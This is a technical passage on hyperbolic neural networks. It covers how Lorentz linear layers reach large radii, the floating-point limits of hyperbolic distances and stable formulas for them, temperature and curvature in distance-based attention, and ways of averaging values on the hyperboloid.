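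Making the tree smaller does not help, because Van der Klis and colleagues also prove that a low-distortion embedding needs a minimum distance between parents and children. A tree of depth h therefore needs a radius proportional to h, and the number of steps the layer needs to reach it grows exponentially with h. The same reasoning applies to queries and keys produced by a weight matrix and then lifted onto the hyperboloid. But the theorem only limits how fast the radius grows during training, so it does not rule out shallow trees or layers that start with large weights.

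Existing networks reach large radii abruptly. In a hyperbolic image classifier with the standard layer, van der Klis and colleagues found that the radius stayed roughly constant from layer to layer, then jumped from 0.5 to 9 at the final normalisation step, where a learned scale factor had grown to compensate for the lack of growth in earlier layers.

### Linear layers that can reach further

Their remedy starts from a geometric reading of the ordinary linear layer. Each output of a flat layer is w·x + b, which is the signed distance from x to the hyperplane where w·x + b = 0, multiplied by the length of w. A hyperplane on the hyperboloid is the set of points with ⟨x,v⟩ = 0 for a suitable vector v. Van der Klis and colleagues build v from the same weights and bias. At c = 1,

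v = (−‖w‖ sinh(b/‖w‖), w cosh(b/‖w‖)),

with the time coordinate first. The layer computes a scaled distance from x to each hyperplane, arsinh⟨x,v⟩, and then places the output point at those distances from the coordinate hyperplanes of the new space. That second step applies sinh, which cancels the arsinh. What remains is very simple: each new space coordinate is ⟨x,v⟩, followed by an activation function if there is one, and the lift supplies the time coordinate.

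So the new layer still ends with a lift, but v grows exponentially with b/‖w‖. A steady change in the bias b therefore multiplies the output's norm and moves the point outwards at a steady rate. Van der Klis and colleagues prove that a number of steps proportional to h is enough for a tree of depth h. After training, one can store v and discard w and b. A single layer then takes 2.1 to 2.4 times as long as a flat one at widths of 16 to 256, and 1.06 times as long at width 4,096. The older Lorentz layer takes 6 to 7 times as long as a flat one at the smaller widths and 1.26 times as long at width 4,096.

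Reaching further out did not improve image classification. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a network of the new layers and the older hyperbolic network both scored 76.1%, while a flat network scored 76.7%. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, all three scored between 94.5% and 94.7%. The new network trained 2.9 times as fast as the older hyperbolic one, but took 4.2 times as long as the flat one.

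*Intrinsic Lorentz Neural Network* also uses distances to hyperplanes but multiplies by the length of the weights outside the arsinh, so the two functions do not cancel. With the normalisation method held fixed, the new layer beat the standard one by 0.17 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.6 to 2.8 points on six tasks that involve recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where cells begin reading a gene. Some of these gains are uncertain. One of the largest, 2.6 points, came on a task where the standard layer's score had a standard deviation of 3.2 across runs. Each training pass through CIFAR-10 took 169 seconds instead of 125.

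In *Rethinking the Fully Hyperbolic Vision Transformer in Polar Coordinates*, Bdeir and Landwehr (2026) return to computing direction and radius separately. Their layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix to get a vector h, which sets the output's direction. At c = 1, the output's radius is arsinh(e^ℓ), where ℓ is a learned combination of ln‖h‖, the input's radius, the input's direction and a bias. When ℓ is large, the radius is close to ℓ + ln 2, so adding 1 to the bias increases the radius by about 1. At the start of training, ℓ equals ln‖h‖, so the layer behaves exactly like the standard one.

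Bdeir and Landwehr repeated a test from van der Klis and colleagues, in which a single layer has to learn to send a fixed input to a target between 1 and 18 units from the origin. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard layer hit the limit of 10,000 steps at radius 5. The polar layer reached every target in 70 to 650 steps. The hyperplane layer of van der Klis and colleagues also reached every target with a cap on the size of its gradients, but without the cap it failed at radius 14 and beyond.

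Replacing the standard layers with polar ones, which also produced the queries and keys, raised a full image transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.2% to 78.0%, averaged over ten runs. This was a small part of the total improvement from 74.0% for the starting Lorentz model to 80.2% for the finished one. A new positional encoding, which tells the network where each image patch lies, added 2.1 points, and changes to the arithmetic and normalisation together added 2.3. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the finished model beat a flat transformer of the same size by 2.2 to 3.5 points, but the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of radius or curvature.

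### How far out the numbers hold

A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant decimal digits, a 64-bit (double-precision) number about sixteen, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, only two or three. In *The Numerical Stability of Hyperbolic Representation Learning*, Mishne, Wan and colleagues (2023) worked out the resulting limits for double precision at c = 1. In Poincaré coordinates, a point more than about 38 units from the origin rounds to the edge of the ball, which is infinitely far away. On the hyperboloid the limit is about 19 units. At that distance the time coordinate is about 10⁸ and its square is about 10¹⁶. Subtracting 1 from a number that large leaves it unchanged, so a program can no longer check whether a point is on the surface.

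A point in the Poincaré ball becomes unusable once it reaches the edge, whereas a point beyond radius 19 on the hyperboloid still has usable space coordinates. The Poincaré ball's extra range is also of little use in training. Mishne and colleagues show that gradient steps shrink so fast near the edge that, from a radius of about 19, rounding can discard them. When they embedded two small simulated trees, the Poincaré embeddings grew to a diameter of about 5 and the Lorentz embeddings to more than 10. The worst-case distortion for the two trees was 4.1 and 7.1 in Poincaré coordinates, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 in Lorentz coordinates.

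*sHGCN* (Arévalo, Molina and Ciudad, 2025) appears to contradict this. It reports that in both models the exponential map and its inverse no longer undo each other beyond vectors of norm 5, 9 and 19 in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. But its Poincaré version of the exponential map, which is common in the literature, sends a vector of norm n to radius 2n, as Mishne and colleagues note about other papers that use it. Norm 19 is therefore radius 38 in the Poincaré model and radius 19 on the hyperboloid. Anyone comparing the two models at equal norms should check for this factor of 2.

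The limits Arévalo and colleagues give for the hyperboloid are also too strict. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026) measured the same round trip, mapping a point onto the surface and back, in *hyperbolix*, their software library for hyperbolic networks. On the hyperboloid, it stayed accurate in 32-bit arithmetic up to radius 20, the largest they tried. Accuracy is harder to maintain when computing the distance between two points.

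### Subtracting two large numbers

The Lorentz inner product subtracts q₀k₀ from the dot product of the space coordinates. For two nearby points at radius r, both terms are about e²ʳ/4 at c = 1, but they differ by only about 1. Each term has a rounding error proportional to its size, and this error remains after the subtraction cancels the digits the terms share.

Suppose that q and k are close together and both have norm 1,000 after the lift, which puts them at radius 7.6. Both terms of −⟨q,k⟩ are then close to a million, where 32-bit numbers are spaced 0.0625 apart. The computed value of −⟨q,k⟩ can be 1 or 1.0625 but nothing in between. These values give distances of 0 and arcosh 1.0625 ≈ 0.35, so the computer can't distinguish points less than about 0.35 apart. Rounding can also produce 0.9375, for which arcosh has no real value. The program then returns NaN ("not a number"), which can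 spread through the rest of the network.

The error mainly affects the nearest keys, which should receive the most attention. An error of 0.06 makes no practical difference for points that are far apart. For example, −⟨q,k⟩ is about a million if q and k point in perpendicular directions.

Bdeir and Landwehr derive the radius at which the error in a distance of about one unit becomes as large as the distance itself. At c = 1, this radius is 18.4 in double precision, 8.3 in 32-bit arithmetic and 2.8 in bfloat16. A typical 64-component query has a norm of about 8. The exponential map puts it at radius 8, just inside the 32-bit limit, and the lift puts it at 2.78, right at the bfloat16 limit. A smaller c does not help a network reach further into the curved region, because the limit and the effect of the curvature both depend on √c·r.

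These failures can go unnoticed. Bdeir and Landwehr describe a training step that should move a point at radius 8 inwards to 7.985. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard formula moved it outwards to 8.14.

The arcosh function causes a separate problem during training. Its derivative is 1/√(z² − 1), which is about 71 at z = 1.0001 and infinite at z = 1. As a query approaches a key, the true gradient of the distance stays finite because the other factor in the chain rule shrinks to 0 at the same rate. When the two points coincide, however, the computer multiplies infinity by zero and gets NaN. To avoid this, many programs force z to be at least slightly greater than 1. With a margin of 10⁻⁷, the derivative is still about 2,000, so it greatly magnifies rounding errors in the other factor. Klein and colleagues add that forcing z into range can hide a failure that would otherwise be obvious, because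 from a radius of about 9 in 32-bit arithmetic the program returns finite but wrong distances.

### Remedies and what each gives up

The most common remedy is clipping, which caps the radius or the norm of the vector before the map. Clipping takes little compute, but it gives up the outer region, which contains most of the space. At c = 1 and one level per unit of radius, a cap at radius 8 leaves space for eight levels of a tree with three children per node. Sarkar's construction from the first section does not fit, because its edges are 36 units long. Clipping also moves all vectors that point the same way and exceed the cap to the same point, which erases any difference in depth between them. Their gradients then contain no information about radius.

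A better formula avoids the subtraction. If a and b are the two radii multiplied by √c, and u and w are the two unit directions, then

sinh²(√c·D/2) = sinh²((a − b)/2) + sinh a · sinh b · ‖u − w‖²/4.

The first term measures the gap in radius and the second measures the gap in direction. Neither can be negative, so adding them doesn't cancel large numbers. Solving for D with arsinh also avoids the infinite derivative of arcosh, although the distance itself still has no well-defined gradient at 0. In the example with norm 1,000, the smallest resolvable distance falls from 0.35 to roughly 0.00006.

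Klein et al. and Bdeir and Landwehr both use this identity. Bdeir and Landwehr measured the error in the squared distance at radius 8 in 32-bit arithmetic. It was 70% with the standard formula and 0.001% with the stable one. By their analysis, the stable formula roughly doubles the usable radius, to 17.3 in 32-bit arithmetic and 6.2 in bfloat16. Beyond that, the points are stored too imprecisely. Klein et al. found that the typical error in a distance of one unit had already reached 10% by radius 16.

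With this approach, a plain matrix multiplication no longer gives the scores. The program has to subtract the two directions before squaring, because the shortcut ‖u − w‖² = 2 − 2u·w brings the cancellation back. A naive implementation stores a separate difference vector for every pair of query and key. Bdeir and Landwehr avoided that with a custom gradient formula and a specialised GPU routine. Their whole model took 58 milliseconds per training step, compared with 52 for the same kind of model with standard Lorentz arithmetic and 21 for a Euclidean transformer.

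The remaining option is to compute only the score in higher precision. Klein and colleagues' library can store a network's weights in 32 bits and run the hyperbolic operations in 64. This keeps the simple formula and raises its radius limit from 8.3 to 18.4, but 64-bit arithmetic is slow on many graphics processors. For a network that trains in bfloat16, computing the score in 32 bits takes much less compute and raises the limit from 2.8 to 8.3, which is more than enough for the lift at ordinary norms.

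The program should convert the space coordinates to the higher precision before computing the time coordinates. At norm 1,000, a time coordinate rounded to 32 bits can be off by 0.00003. Multiplying it by the other time coordinate increases the error to 0.03, and if both are rounded, the total error can reach 0.06, as large as before.

Code can put every point on the hyperboloid and still be wrong. Klein and colleagues point out that a missing factor of √c has no effect at c = 1, and that at other values of c the faulty code still produces valid points and still trains. They also found two swapped terms in the formula that *Intrinsic Lorentz Neural Network* uses to join several points into one. The formula is meant to keep the typical radius unchanged. With the swap, joining N points makes the norm of the space coordinates too large by a factor of about N, yet the result still lies on the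 surface. A more informative test is to place vectors of known norm on a hyperboloid with c ≠ 1 and compare their radii with the values the formulas predict.

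## Turning Lorentz distance into attention weights

Once the queries and keys are on the hyperboloid, the layer has to turn their distances into weights. The usual method puts a minus sign in front of the Lorentz distance, so that nearer keys get larger weights, then divides by a temperature τ and applies the softmax:

weight_j = exp(−D(q,k_j)/τ) / Σ_m exp(−D(q,k_m)/τ)

*Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) calls a softmax of negated scores a softmin. As the temperature τ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the nearest key, and as τ grows, the weights become equal. *Kuramoto Attention* (2026) describes the same behaviour as a compromise. Applied to distances, its result shows that these weights minimise the weighted average distance to the keys minus τ times the entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread.

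Scaled dot-product attention uses q·k where Lorentz attention uses −D, and √d where it uses τ. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so it does not matter that −D is never positive. The important difference is that −D has a maximum, reached when the key and query coincide, while the dot product has none, because lengthening a key that points in the query's direction always raises its score.

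The two scores also change at different rates. Write z for −c⟨q,k⟩, so that D = arcosh(z)/√c. Since arcosh z = ln(z + √(z² − 1)), the numerator of the weight is

exp(−D/τ) = (z + √(z² − 1))^(−1/(√c·τ)) ≈ (2z)^(−1/(√c·τ)),

where the approximation is good once z exceeds about 3. The weight therefore falls as a power of the inner product, whereas in ordinary attention it changes exponentially with the dot product. A power law is much flatter unless the exponent is large, which requires a small temperature.

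### The squared Lorentzian distance as a dot product

Chen, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Fully Hyperbolic Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced HyboNet, leave out the arcosh. Their score is the negative of the squared Lorentzian distance, −2/c − 2⟨q,k⟩, divided by the square root of the dimension. Writing out the inner product gives

2/c + 2⟨q,k⟩ = 2/c + 2(q·k − q₀k₀),

where q·k covers only the space coordinates. The term 2/c is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax, and each weight is proportional to exp(2(q·k − q₀k₀)/τ).

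This is dot-product attention with one extra coordinate, −q₀ for the query and k₀ for the key, so standard attention software can compute it. A head with 63 space coordinates and one time coordinate keeps its width of 64.

For a fixed query, q₀ is constant, while k₀ = √(1/c + ‖k‖²) grows with the length of the key, so the second term penalizes long keys. If all the keys have the same length, the penalty cancels too, leaving ordinary dot-product attention at any curvature. This score therefore has no advantage over dot-product attention in a network that scales its keys to one fixed length before the lift.

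Squared Euclidean distance has a similar penalty. In its expansion from the first section, ‖q‖² is the same for every key and cancels, which leaves a score of 2q·k − ‖k‖². *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) uses this expansion to prove that attention by squared Euclidean distance equals scaled dot-product attention when all the keys have the same norm. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proposes a Euclidean distance score to limit how much a layer's output can change when its input changes slightly. *Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners* (2025) adopts one to make scores depend on both angle and length, and computes it as a scaled dot product plus a bias term.

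The flat and hyperbolic quantities differ by a single term:

squared Lorentzian distance = ‖q − k‖² − (q₀ − k₀)².

So the hyperbolic version is the flat one with a discount for any difference between the time coordinates. As c approaches 0 with the vectors held fixed, the discount vanishes. The table shows its effect at c = 1 for a lifted query of norm 8:

| Key | Dot product | Squared Euclidean distance | Squared Lorentzian distance |
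|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the query | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Same direction, norm 16 | 128 | 64 | 0.5 |
| At the origin | 0 | 64 | 14.1 |
| Perpendicular, norm 8 | 0 | 128 | 128 |
| Opposite, norm 8 | −64 | 256 | 256 |

On the hyperboloid, moving along the query's own direction adds almost no distance. A key at the origin is fairly close to every query, as the root of a tree is fairly close to every node. Among keys at 60 degrees to this query, the best match has norm 4 in flat space but only 0.57 on the hyperboloid.

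Short keys therefore get large attention weights. With both squared distances divided by 16, the key at the origin gets about 1,200 times as much weight as the perpendicular key on the hyperboloid and 55 times as much in flat space. The dot product gives the two keys equal weight. This preference for short keys helps if they represent general concepts relevant to many queries. Otherwise, a few short keys may take attention away from better matches.

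### Same ranking, different sharpness

Because arcosh is an increasing function, the Lorentz distance and the squared Lorentzian distance rank the keys identically for any query. A system that only retrieves the ten nearest keys would return the same ten with either one. The softmax also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, and these differ greatly, since

squared Lorentzian distance = (2/c)(cosh(√c·D) − 1).

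The squared Lorentzian distance is close to D² at short distances but grows exponentially at long ones. For the perpendicular key in the table, D is 4.87 and D² is 23.7, but the squared Lorentzian distance is 128. In their paper on *Latte*, a hyperbolic model that classifies brain recordings, Bdeir, Burchert and colleagues (2026) write the Lorentz distance as d and the squared Lorentzian distance as d², which wrongly suggests that the second is the square of the first.

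The divisor affects how sharp the attention weights are. *AgForce Enables Antigen-conditioned Generative Antibody Design* divides the Lorentz distance by the square root of the head width, as ordinary attention does with the dot product. It uses c = 1 and four heads that share 256 dimensions, so each head has 64 dimensions and the divisor is 8.

Suppose the queries and keys all have norm 8, which is typical for a head of this width. After the lift, every time coordinate is √65, so z = 65 − q·k. Dot products between such vectors are typically about 8 in magnitude, so a key with q·k = 16 is a fairly good match and one with q·k = −16 is a fairly bad one.

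The distances to these two keys are arcosh 49 ≈ 4.585 and arcosh 81 ≈ 5.088. Dividing the difference of 0.503 by 8 gives 0.063, so the good match gets exp(0.063) ≈ 1.065 times the weight of the bad one. With the scaled dot product, the scores are 2 and −2, and the ratio of the weights is e⁴ ≈ 55.

A key identical to the query is at Lorentz distance 0 and an opposite key is at distance 5.55, so the identical key gets only twice the weight of the opposite one. With the dot product, it gets about nine million times as much.

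The next table compares several scores on the same vectors. The last column gives the weight of a key identical to the query when the other 99 keys are perpendicular to it. With equal weights, each key would get 1%.

| Score | Ratio, q·k = 16 to q·k = −16 | Ratio, identical to opposite | Weight of the identical key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product / 8 | 55 | 8.9 million | 97% |
| −D / 8 | 1.065 | 2.0 | 1.8% |
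| −D | 1.65 | 258 | 57% |
| −8D | 56 | about 2 × 10¹⁹ | almost 100% |
| −D² / 8 | 1.84 | 47 | 16% |
| −(squared Lorentzian distance) / 8 | about 3,000 | about 8 × 10¹³ | 99.999% |
| −(squared Lorentzian distance) / 16 | 55 | 8.9 million | 97% |

The last row matches the first because all the keys have the same length. Chen, Han and colleagues divide by √d, which therefore makes attention twice as sensitive to the dot product as ordinary attention. Dividing by 2√d would give the ordinary scale.

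These figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured in a trained network. They assume a norm of 8, which training can change. If the angles stay the same, however, longer vectors raise the ratio of 1.065 only to 1.066 at most. With a divisor of 8, an identical key would need a norm of about 4.4 million to get 55 times the weight of an opposite one.

Changing the map also has a limited effect. The exponential map sends a vector of norm 8 to radius 8 instead of 2.78. With −D/8, this raises the weight ratio between identical and opposite keys from 2.0 to 7.4, but the ratio between the fairly good and fairly bad matches is still about 1.07. The squared Lorentzian distance becomes too large with this map. It is about 4.4 million between perpendicular points at radius 8, so almost any divisor of ordinary size would put all the weight on one key.

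### Setting the temperature

The argument that led Vaswani and colleagues to divide dot products by √d leads to multiplying Lorentz distances by √d. Take c = 1 and let the vectors have norm √d. The dot products vary by about √d from key to key. Since arcosh(z) changes by about 1/z for each unit change in z, and z is about d, the distances vary by only about 1/√d. To give the scores a spread of about 1, the layer has to divide the distances by τ = 1/√d. With 64 dimensions that means multiplying by 8, and the table shows that −8D gives nearly the same ratio as the dot product for moderate matches.

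*BusemannFormer* (2026), a graph transformer, multiplies its score by a learned multiplier for each head, initialized at this value, √d. The score depends on horospheres rather than distances, but it is also logarithmic in the coordinates. A second version also increases the multiplier for queries farther from the origin, which sharpens their attention without changing the order of the keys.

No single temperature makes the Lorentz distance behave like the dot product for all keys. With a score of −8D, moderate matches get weights in the right ratio, but a key identical to the query dominates far more than it would in ordinary attention. This happens because the logarithm is steep near the query and flat far from it, and changing the temperature scales both parts by the same factor.

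Trees give a second reason for a low temperature. Suppose that an embedding reproduces a tree with b children per node and edges of length ℓ, and that the query is at the root. There are b^m keys at depth m, and each has a weight proportional to exp(−mℓ/τ). The total weight at that depth is proportional to (b·exp(−ℓ/τ))^m, so it falls with depth only if

τ < ℓ / ln b.

With three children per node and edges of length 1, τ has to be below 0.91 for the total weight per level to decrease with depth. At τ = 8, each level gets about 2.6 times the total weight of the level above it, so the deepest level gets most of the weight even though its keys are the farthest away.

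A learned temperature τ lets training adjust how sharp the attention weights are. Gulcehre and colleagues multiply the distance by β = 1/τ, which can be fixed or learned. *A Fully Hyperbolic Neural Model for Hierarchical Multi-Class Classification* (López and Strube, 2020) learns β in a model that assigns types such as "person" or "musician" to a phrase in a sentence. The trained attention concentrated on the phrase itself and gave very low weights to the other words, so a softmax of Lorentz distances can become sharp when β is learned.

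*Fisher-Rao Geodesic Attention* (2026) learns one temperature per layer for its hyperbolic score, where distances have no upper limit. The squared distance in its spherical score never exceeds π², and that score uses a fixed temperature of 1, which worked slightly better than a learned one in a single run.

The starting temperature matters even when the temperature is learned. If the score starts as −D/8 in the example, raising q·k by 1 raises the score by about 1/520, compared with 1/8 in ordinary attention. The gradients used to learn which keys should get more weight are therefore about 65 times smaller at the start, although optimisers that rescale gradients partly compensate. Learning ln τ is also safer than learning β, because an unconstrained β could become negative, which would give the farthest keys the most weight.

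Papers name the scaling factor differently. *BusemannFormer* calls its multiplier a temperature, and *Kuramoto Attention* uses τ for an inverse temperature. Someone who copies a starting value of 8 without checking whether to multiply or divide by it could make the attention 64 times too flat or too sharp.

### Curvature and temperature

Changing the curvature can have exactly the same effect as changing the temperature. Multiplying every coordinate of every query and key by a positive number a moves the points to a hyperboloid of curvature −c/a² and multiplies all the distances by a. If τ is also multiplied by a, D/τ stays the same, and so does every weight. Alvarado gives this identity for squared distances, where τ must be multiplied by a². The squared Lorentzian distance also requires a factor of a².

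The network can rescale the coordinates itself, because learned matrices produce the queries and keys. Doubling a vector and lifting it at c = 0.25 gives twice the point that the original vector gives at c = 1. A layer with c = 1 and τ = 0.5 therefore has the same attention weights as one with c = 0.25, τ = 1 and vectors twice as long. If the matrices and the temperature are free, a layer with c fixed at 1 can produce every pattern of attention weights that a layer with learned c can.

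Training can still proceed differently when c is learned. The equivalence also fails if another setting, such as a cap on the radius or a penalty on large weights, stays fixed while c changes. Alvarado therefore recommends checking how the temperature, initial radius and clipping threshold were set in any experiment that varies the curvature.

If the temperature is fixed, a learned c can partly replace it. In the example with −D/8, lowering c from 1 to 0.25 without changing the vectors raises the ratio between the good and bad matches from 1.065 to 1.128. Halving the temperature at c = 1 raises it to 1.134. A network that needs sharper attention could lower c even if its data are strongly tree-like. Someone who treats the final c as a measurement of the data would then wrongly conclude that the data were nearly flat.

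The products √c·r and √c·τ are more informative than c alone, and neither changes under the rescaling. The first shows how far into the curved region a point lies, and the second shows how sharply the weights fall with distance. For the squared Lorentzian distance, the second product is c·τ. Comparing a model that learns the curvature with one that fixes c = 1 and learns the temperature can show whether learning the curvature helps.

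### Adding a bias or using a sigmoid

Gulcehre and colleagues also subtract a learned bias from the score before turning it into a weight. With a softmax, a bias shared by all the keys multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same number, so it has no effect. It matters if the layer uses a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately:

weight_j = 1 / (1 + exp((D(q,k_j) − ρ)/τ))

This is their formula with the bias written as a threshold distance ρ. A key at distance ρ gets a weight of ½, nearer keys get more, and farther keys get less. Without the bias, ρ is 0 and no key can get a weight above ½, because distances are never negative. A reasonable starting value for ρ is the typical distance between queries and keys, which is about 4.9 in the example.

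Gulcehre and colleagues tried the sigmoid because some tasks, such as answering questions about an image, may require attention to several objects without making them compete for weight. In a softmax, adding a second relevant key reduces the weight on the first. Their hyperbolic average partly restores this effect because it divides by the total weight. When all the keys are far beyond the threshold, the sigmoid is nearly proportional to exp(−D/τ), so dividing by the total gives almost the same weights as a softmax. The two differ mainly for keys inside the threshold, which all get nearly full weight under the sigmoid.

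If attention sums the weighted values without dividing by the total weight, the output can also be close to zero when no key is near the query. The drawback is that the output grows with the number of nearby keys.

The evidence does not consistently favour one function. Gulcehre and colleagues got better translations with the sigmoid, while López and Strube got better results with the softmax. López and Strube also removed the bias because it went to zero in all their experiments. They suggest that the biases in the layers that produce the queries and keys made up for it. A simpler explanation for the softmax is that adding the same bias to every score cannot change the weights.

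### Choosing between the two distances

The Lorentz distance is a better choice than the squared Lorentzian distance when relevance should fall gradually with the number of edges between two items. In a low-distortion embedding, each extra edge multiplies the weight by roughly exp(−ℓ/τ). The squared Lorentzian distance grows exponentially with the number of edges, so the weights are almost zero beyond the first few edges.

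The Lorentz distance also limits how much the weights can change when a query moves. By the triangle inequality, moving the query a distance ε changes its distance to any key by at most ε. The ratio between the weights of two keys therefore changes by a factor of at most exp(2ε/τ), however far away the keys are. The squared Lorentzian distance has no such limit, because it changes faster the farther away a key is.

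The squared Lorentzian distance takes less computation and is easier to differentiate because it avoids the arcosh. Bdeir and colleagues use it in their attention layer, which follows Chen, Han and colleagues. They also use it in their classifier, where they describe it as "better defined and computationally more efficient". It is still affected by rounding errors in the Lorentz inner product.

Comparing every query with every key takes a lot of computation when inputs are long. Some faster methods replace each vector with a list of features whose dot products approximate the unnormalised weights. *Fisher-Rao Geodesic Attention* points out that these methods need a positive-definite similarity function, meaning one that behaves like a dot product between features. In hyperbolic space, exp(−βD) is positive-definite for every positive β, but exp(−βD²) is not. The score from squared Lorentzian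 distance is already a dot product with one extra coordinate, so methods that approximate ordinary dot-product attention for separate queries and keys can be applied to it, though they may be less accurate when the coordinates are large.

With the lift and c = 1, τ = 2√d is a sensible starting value for the squared Lorentzian distance and τ = 1/√d for the Lorentz distance, with τ learned in both cases. Starting the squared distance at τ = 2√d reproduces ordinary attention when the keys have equal lengths, which makes it easier to compare with an ordinary attention layer. With the exponential map, the squared Lorentzian distance is safe only if the network keeps the radii small.

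### What to log during training

Attention entropy shows whether the layer is selecting keys or just averaging them. For weights w_j it is

H = −Σ_j w_j ln w_j,

and exp(H) can be read as the effective number of keys. In the example with one identical key and 99 perpendicular ones, the effective number is 1.3 with the scaled dot product and 99.7 with −D/8. Dividing H by ln N, where N is the number of keys available to the query, allows comparison between inputs of different lengths. Padding and masked keys should not count towards N.

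At the start of training, if there are many keys and their scores are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation s, the effective number of keys (the exponential of the entropy) is about N·exp(−s²/2). Ordinary attention has s ≈ 1, so its effective number starts at about 61% of N. A layer that starts above 99% probably has too high a temperature. If its entropy never falls, the layer is averaging the values almost equally, and a comparison between geometries will reveal little about either. Entropy should be logged separately for each head, since an average can hide one sharp head among several flat ones.

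Radii should be logged as √c·r, with the median and upper tail reported separately for queries and keys. Alvarado also recommends recording the fraction of points that were projected back into the allowed region. A large fraction means the cap is determining the radii.

For the squared Lorentzian distance, the spread of the key lengths matters as much as their typical value. One can replace every k₀ with the average k₀ over the keys and recompute the weights. If the weights barely change, the penalty on long keys has almost no effect, and the layer is computing ordinary dot-product attention.

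The temperature should be logged for each head alongside c, as √c·τ for the Lorentz distance or c·τ for the squared Lorentzian distance. If c falls during training while √c·τ and √c·r stay constant, only the layer's units have changed. If √c·τ falls while the radii stay the same, the attention has become sharper, and its entropy should fall too.

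## Averaging the values

A layer that computes its weights from hyperbolic distance can average the values in either flat or hyperbolic space. Gulcehre and colleagues built both versions for answering questions about simple images. The choice matters because a hyperbolic average can lie much nearer the origin than the values it combines, and the output then loses the depth that the radius represented.

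### Averages computed in flat space

The ordinary weighted sum is

m = Σ_j w_j v_j.

The weighted mean of the values minimises the weighted sum of squared Euclidean distances to them, and a single matrix multiplication computes this mean for all the queries.

A weighted sum of values on the hyperboloid generally lies off the surface. One remedy is to average only the space coordinates. *Hyperbolic Heterogeneous Graph Transformer* (2026) leaves the time coordinate out of the sum and reattaches it afterwards, to stop the numbers from exploding or vanishing. If the new time coordinate comes from the lift, this method takes the ordinary flat average of the space coordinates and lifts the result onto the hyperboloid.

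The tangent-space mean uses the logarithmic map, which reverses the exponential map. At the origin, it turns a value at radius r in direction u into the flat vector r·u. The layer averages these vectors and maps the result back:

m = exp_o(Σ_j w_j log_o(v_j)).

Averaging the values in a tangent space minimises squared distances between the flat vectors, not between the points on the hyperboloid. It takes one logarithmic map per value and one exponential map per output.

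A tangent-space mean may add no curvature. If the network placed its values with the exponential map at the origin, the logarithmic map undoes that step, and the layer averages the original flat vectors. Alvarado shows that the same cancellation occurs throughout a stack of layers if they all work in the tangent space at the same point. Between its first and last maps, such a stack is an ordinary flat network. The logarithmic map does not undo the lift, because at c = 1 it shortens a vector of norm n to arsinh n before the averaging.

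The tangent-space mean also depends on where the origin is. Moving all the values by the same hyperbolic translation and then averaging them generally gives a different point from averaging first and moving the result.

### Averages computed on the hyperboloid

The Fréchet mean is the point z that minimises

Σ_j w_j D(z,v_j)².

The flat average is the point that minimizes the weighted sum of squared Euclidean distances to the values. Replacing Euclidean distance with Lorentz distance gives its direct hyperbolic counterpart, z, which is always unique and does not depend on the origin. At z, the weighted displacements to the values sum to zero: Σ_j w_j log_z(v_j) = 0.

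No general formula gives this point, so a program has to start from a guess and repeatedly move z in the direction of the weighted sum of displacements. Alvarado points out that a graph network takes exactly one such step when it averages a node's neighbours in the tangent space at that node. In experiments by Chen, Han and colleagues, the Fréchet mean was 400 times slower than the Lorentz centroid and did not improve performance.

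The Lorentz centroid takes the weighted sum of all d + 1 coordinates and rescales it to put it back on the surface:

s = Σ_j w_j v_j

μ = s / √(−c⟨s,s⟩)

The centroid μ minimises the weighted sum of squared Lorentzian distances to the values. For any point z, that sum equals −2/c − 2⟨z,s⟩, where s is the weighted sum of the values. Since s is a positive multiple of μ, the expression is smallest where −⟨z,μ⟩ is smallest, which is at z = μ. After s is computed, finding the centroid takes only one inner product, a square root and a division per output.

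The Einstein midpoint is a weighted average in Klein coordinates, with extra weight on distant points. At c = 1 it is

k = Σ_j w_j γ_j k_j / Σ_j w_j γ_j, where γ_j = 1/√(1 − ‖k_j‖²).

The Einstein midpoint and the centroid are the same point. Klein coordinates are the space coordinates divided by the time coordinate, and γ_j equals the time coordinate of v_j, so γ_j k_j gives the space coordinates of v_j. The midpoint formula therefore reduces to the space part of s divided by its time part, which gives the Klein coordinates of the centroid μ. Chen, Han and colleagues preferred the centroid partly because they mistakenly thought the Einstein midpoint did not minimise a sum of squared distances. They left open whether the midpoint had a meaning on the hyperboloid.

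Zhang, Sebe and Chen (2026) also equate the two averages in *Klein Neural Networks++*. *Hyperbolic Neural Networks++* (2020) proves that the Einstein midpoint matches the Möbius midpoint, a formula in Poincaré coordinates. López and Strube used the Möbius midpoint to avoid switching between coordinate systems. The choice of formula among these three affects speed and rounding error but not the geometry.

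When c is not 1, the formula for γ has to match the scaling of the Klein coordinates. *HyFL-CLIP* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines Klein coordinates that fill a ball of radius 1 at every curvature, but prints γ as 1/√(1 − c‖k‖²). For those coordinates, γ should be 1/√(1 − ‖k‖²). When c > 1, the printed formula can require the square root of a negative number.

### Two values at the same depth

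Let c = 1, and take two values at radius 3, each 45 degrees from a common axis, with equal weights. By symmetry, every average lies on the axis. In the tangent-space mean, the sideways parts of the two vectors cancel, which leaves a radius of 3 cos 45° ≈ 2.12. The Fréchet mean and the Lorentz centroid both lie at the midpoint of the shortest path between the values, as they do for any two points with equal weights. The radius of that midpoint is

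artanh(tanh 3 · cos 45°) ≈ 0.87,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh(x) = sinh(x)/cosh(x). The midpoint is 2.66 from each value, while the tangent-space mean is 3.29 from each.

The table shows what happens at other radii. It includes the average of the space coordinates followed by a lift.

| Radius of both values | Space coordinates, then lift | Tangent-space mean | Geodesic midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
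| 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2.66 | 2.12 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 9.65 | 7.07 | 0.88 |

As the values move outwards, so do the flat averages, but the midpoint never gets farther than artanh(cos 45°) ≈ 0.88 from the origin. Alvarado works out this example for the tangent-space mean and the midpoint, and concludes that two layers with identical attention weights can produce outputs at very different depths if they average differently.

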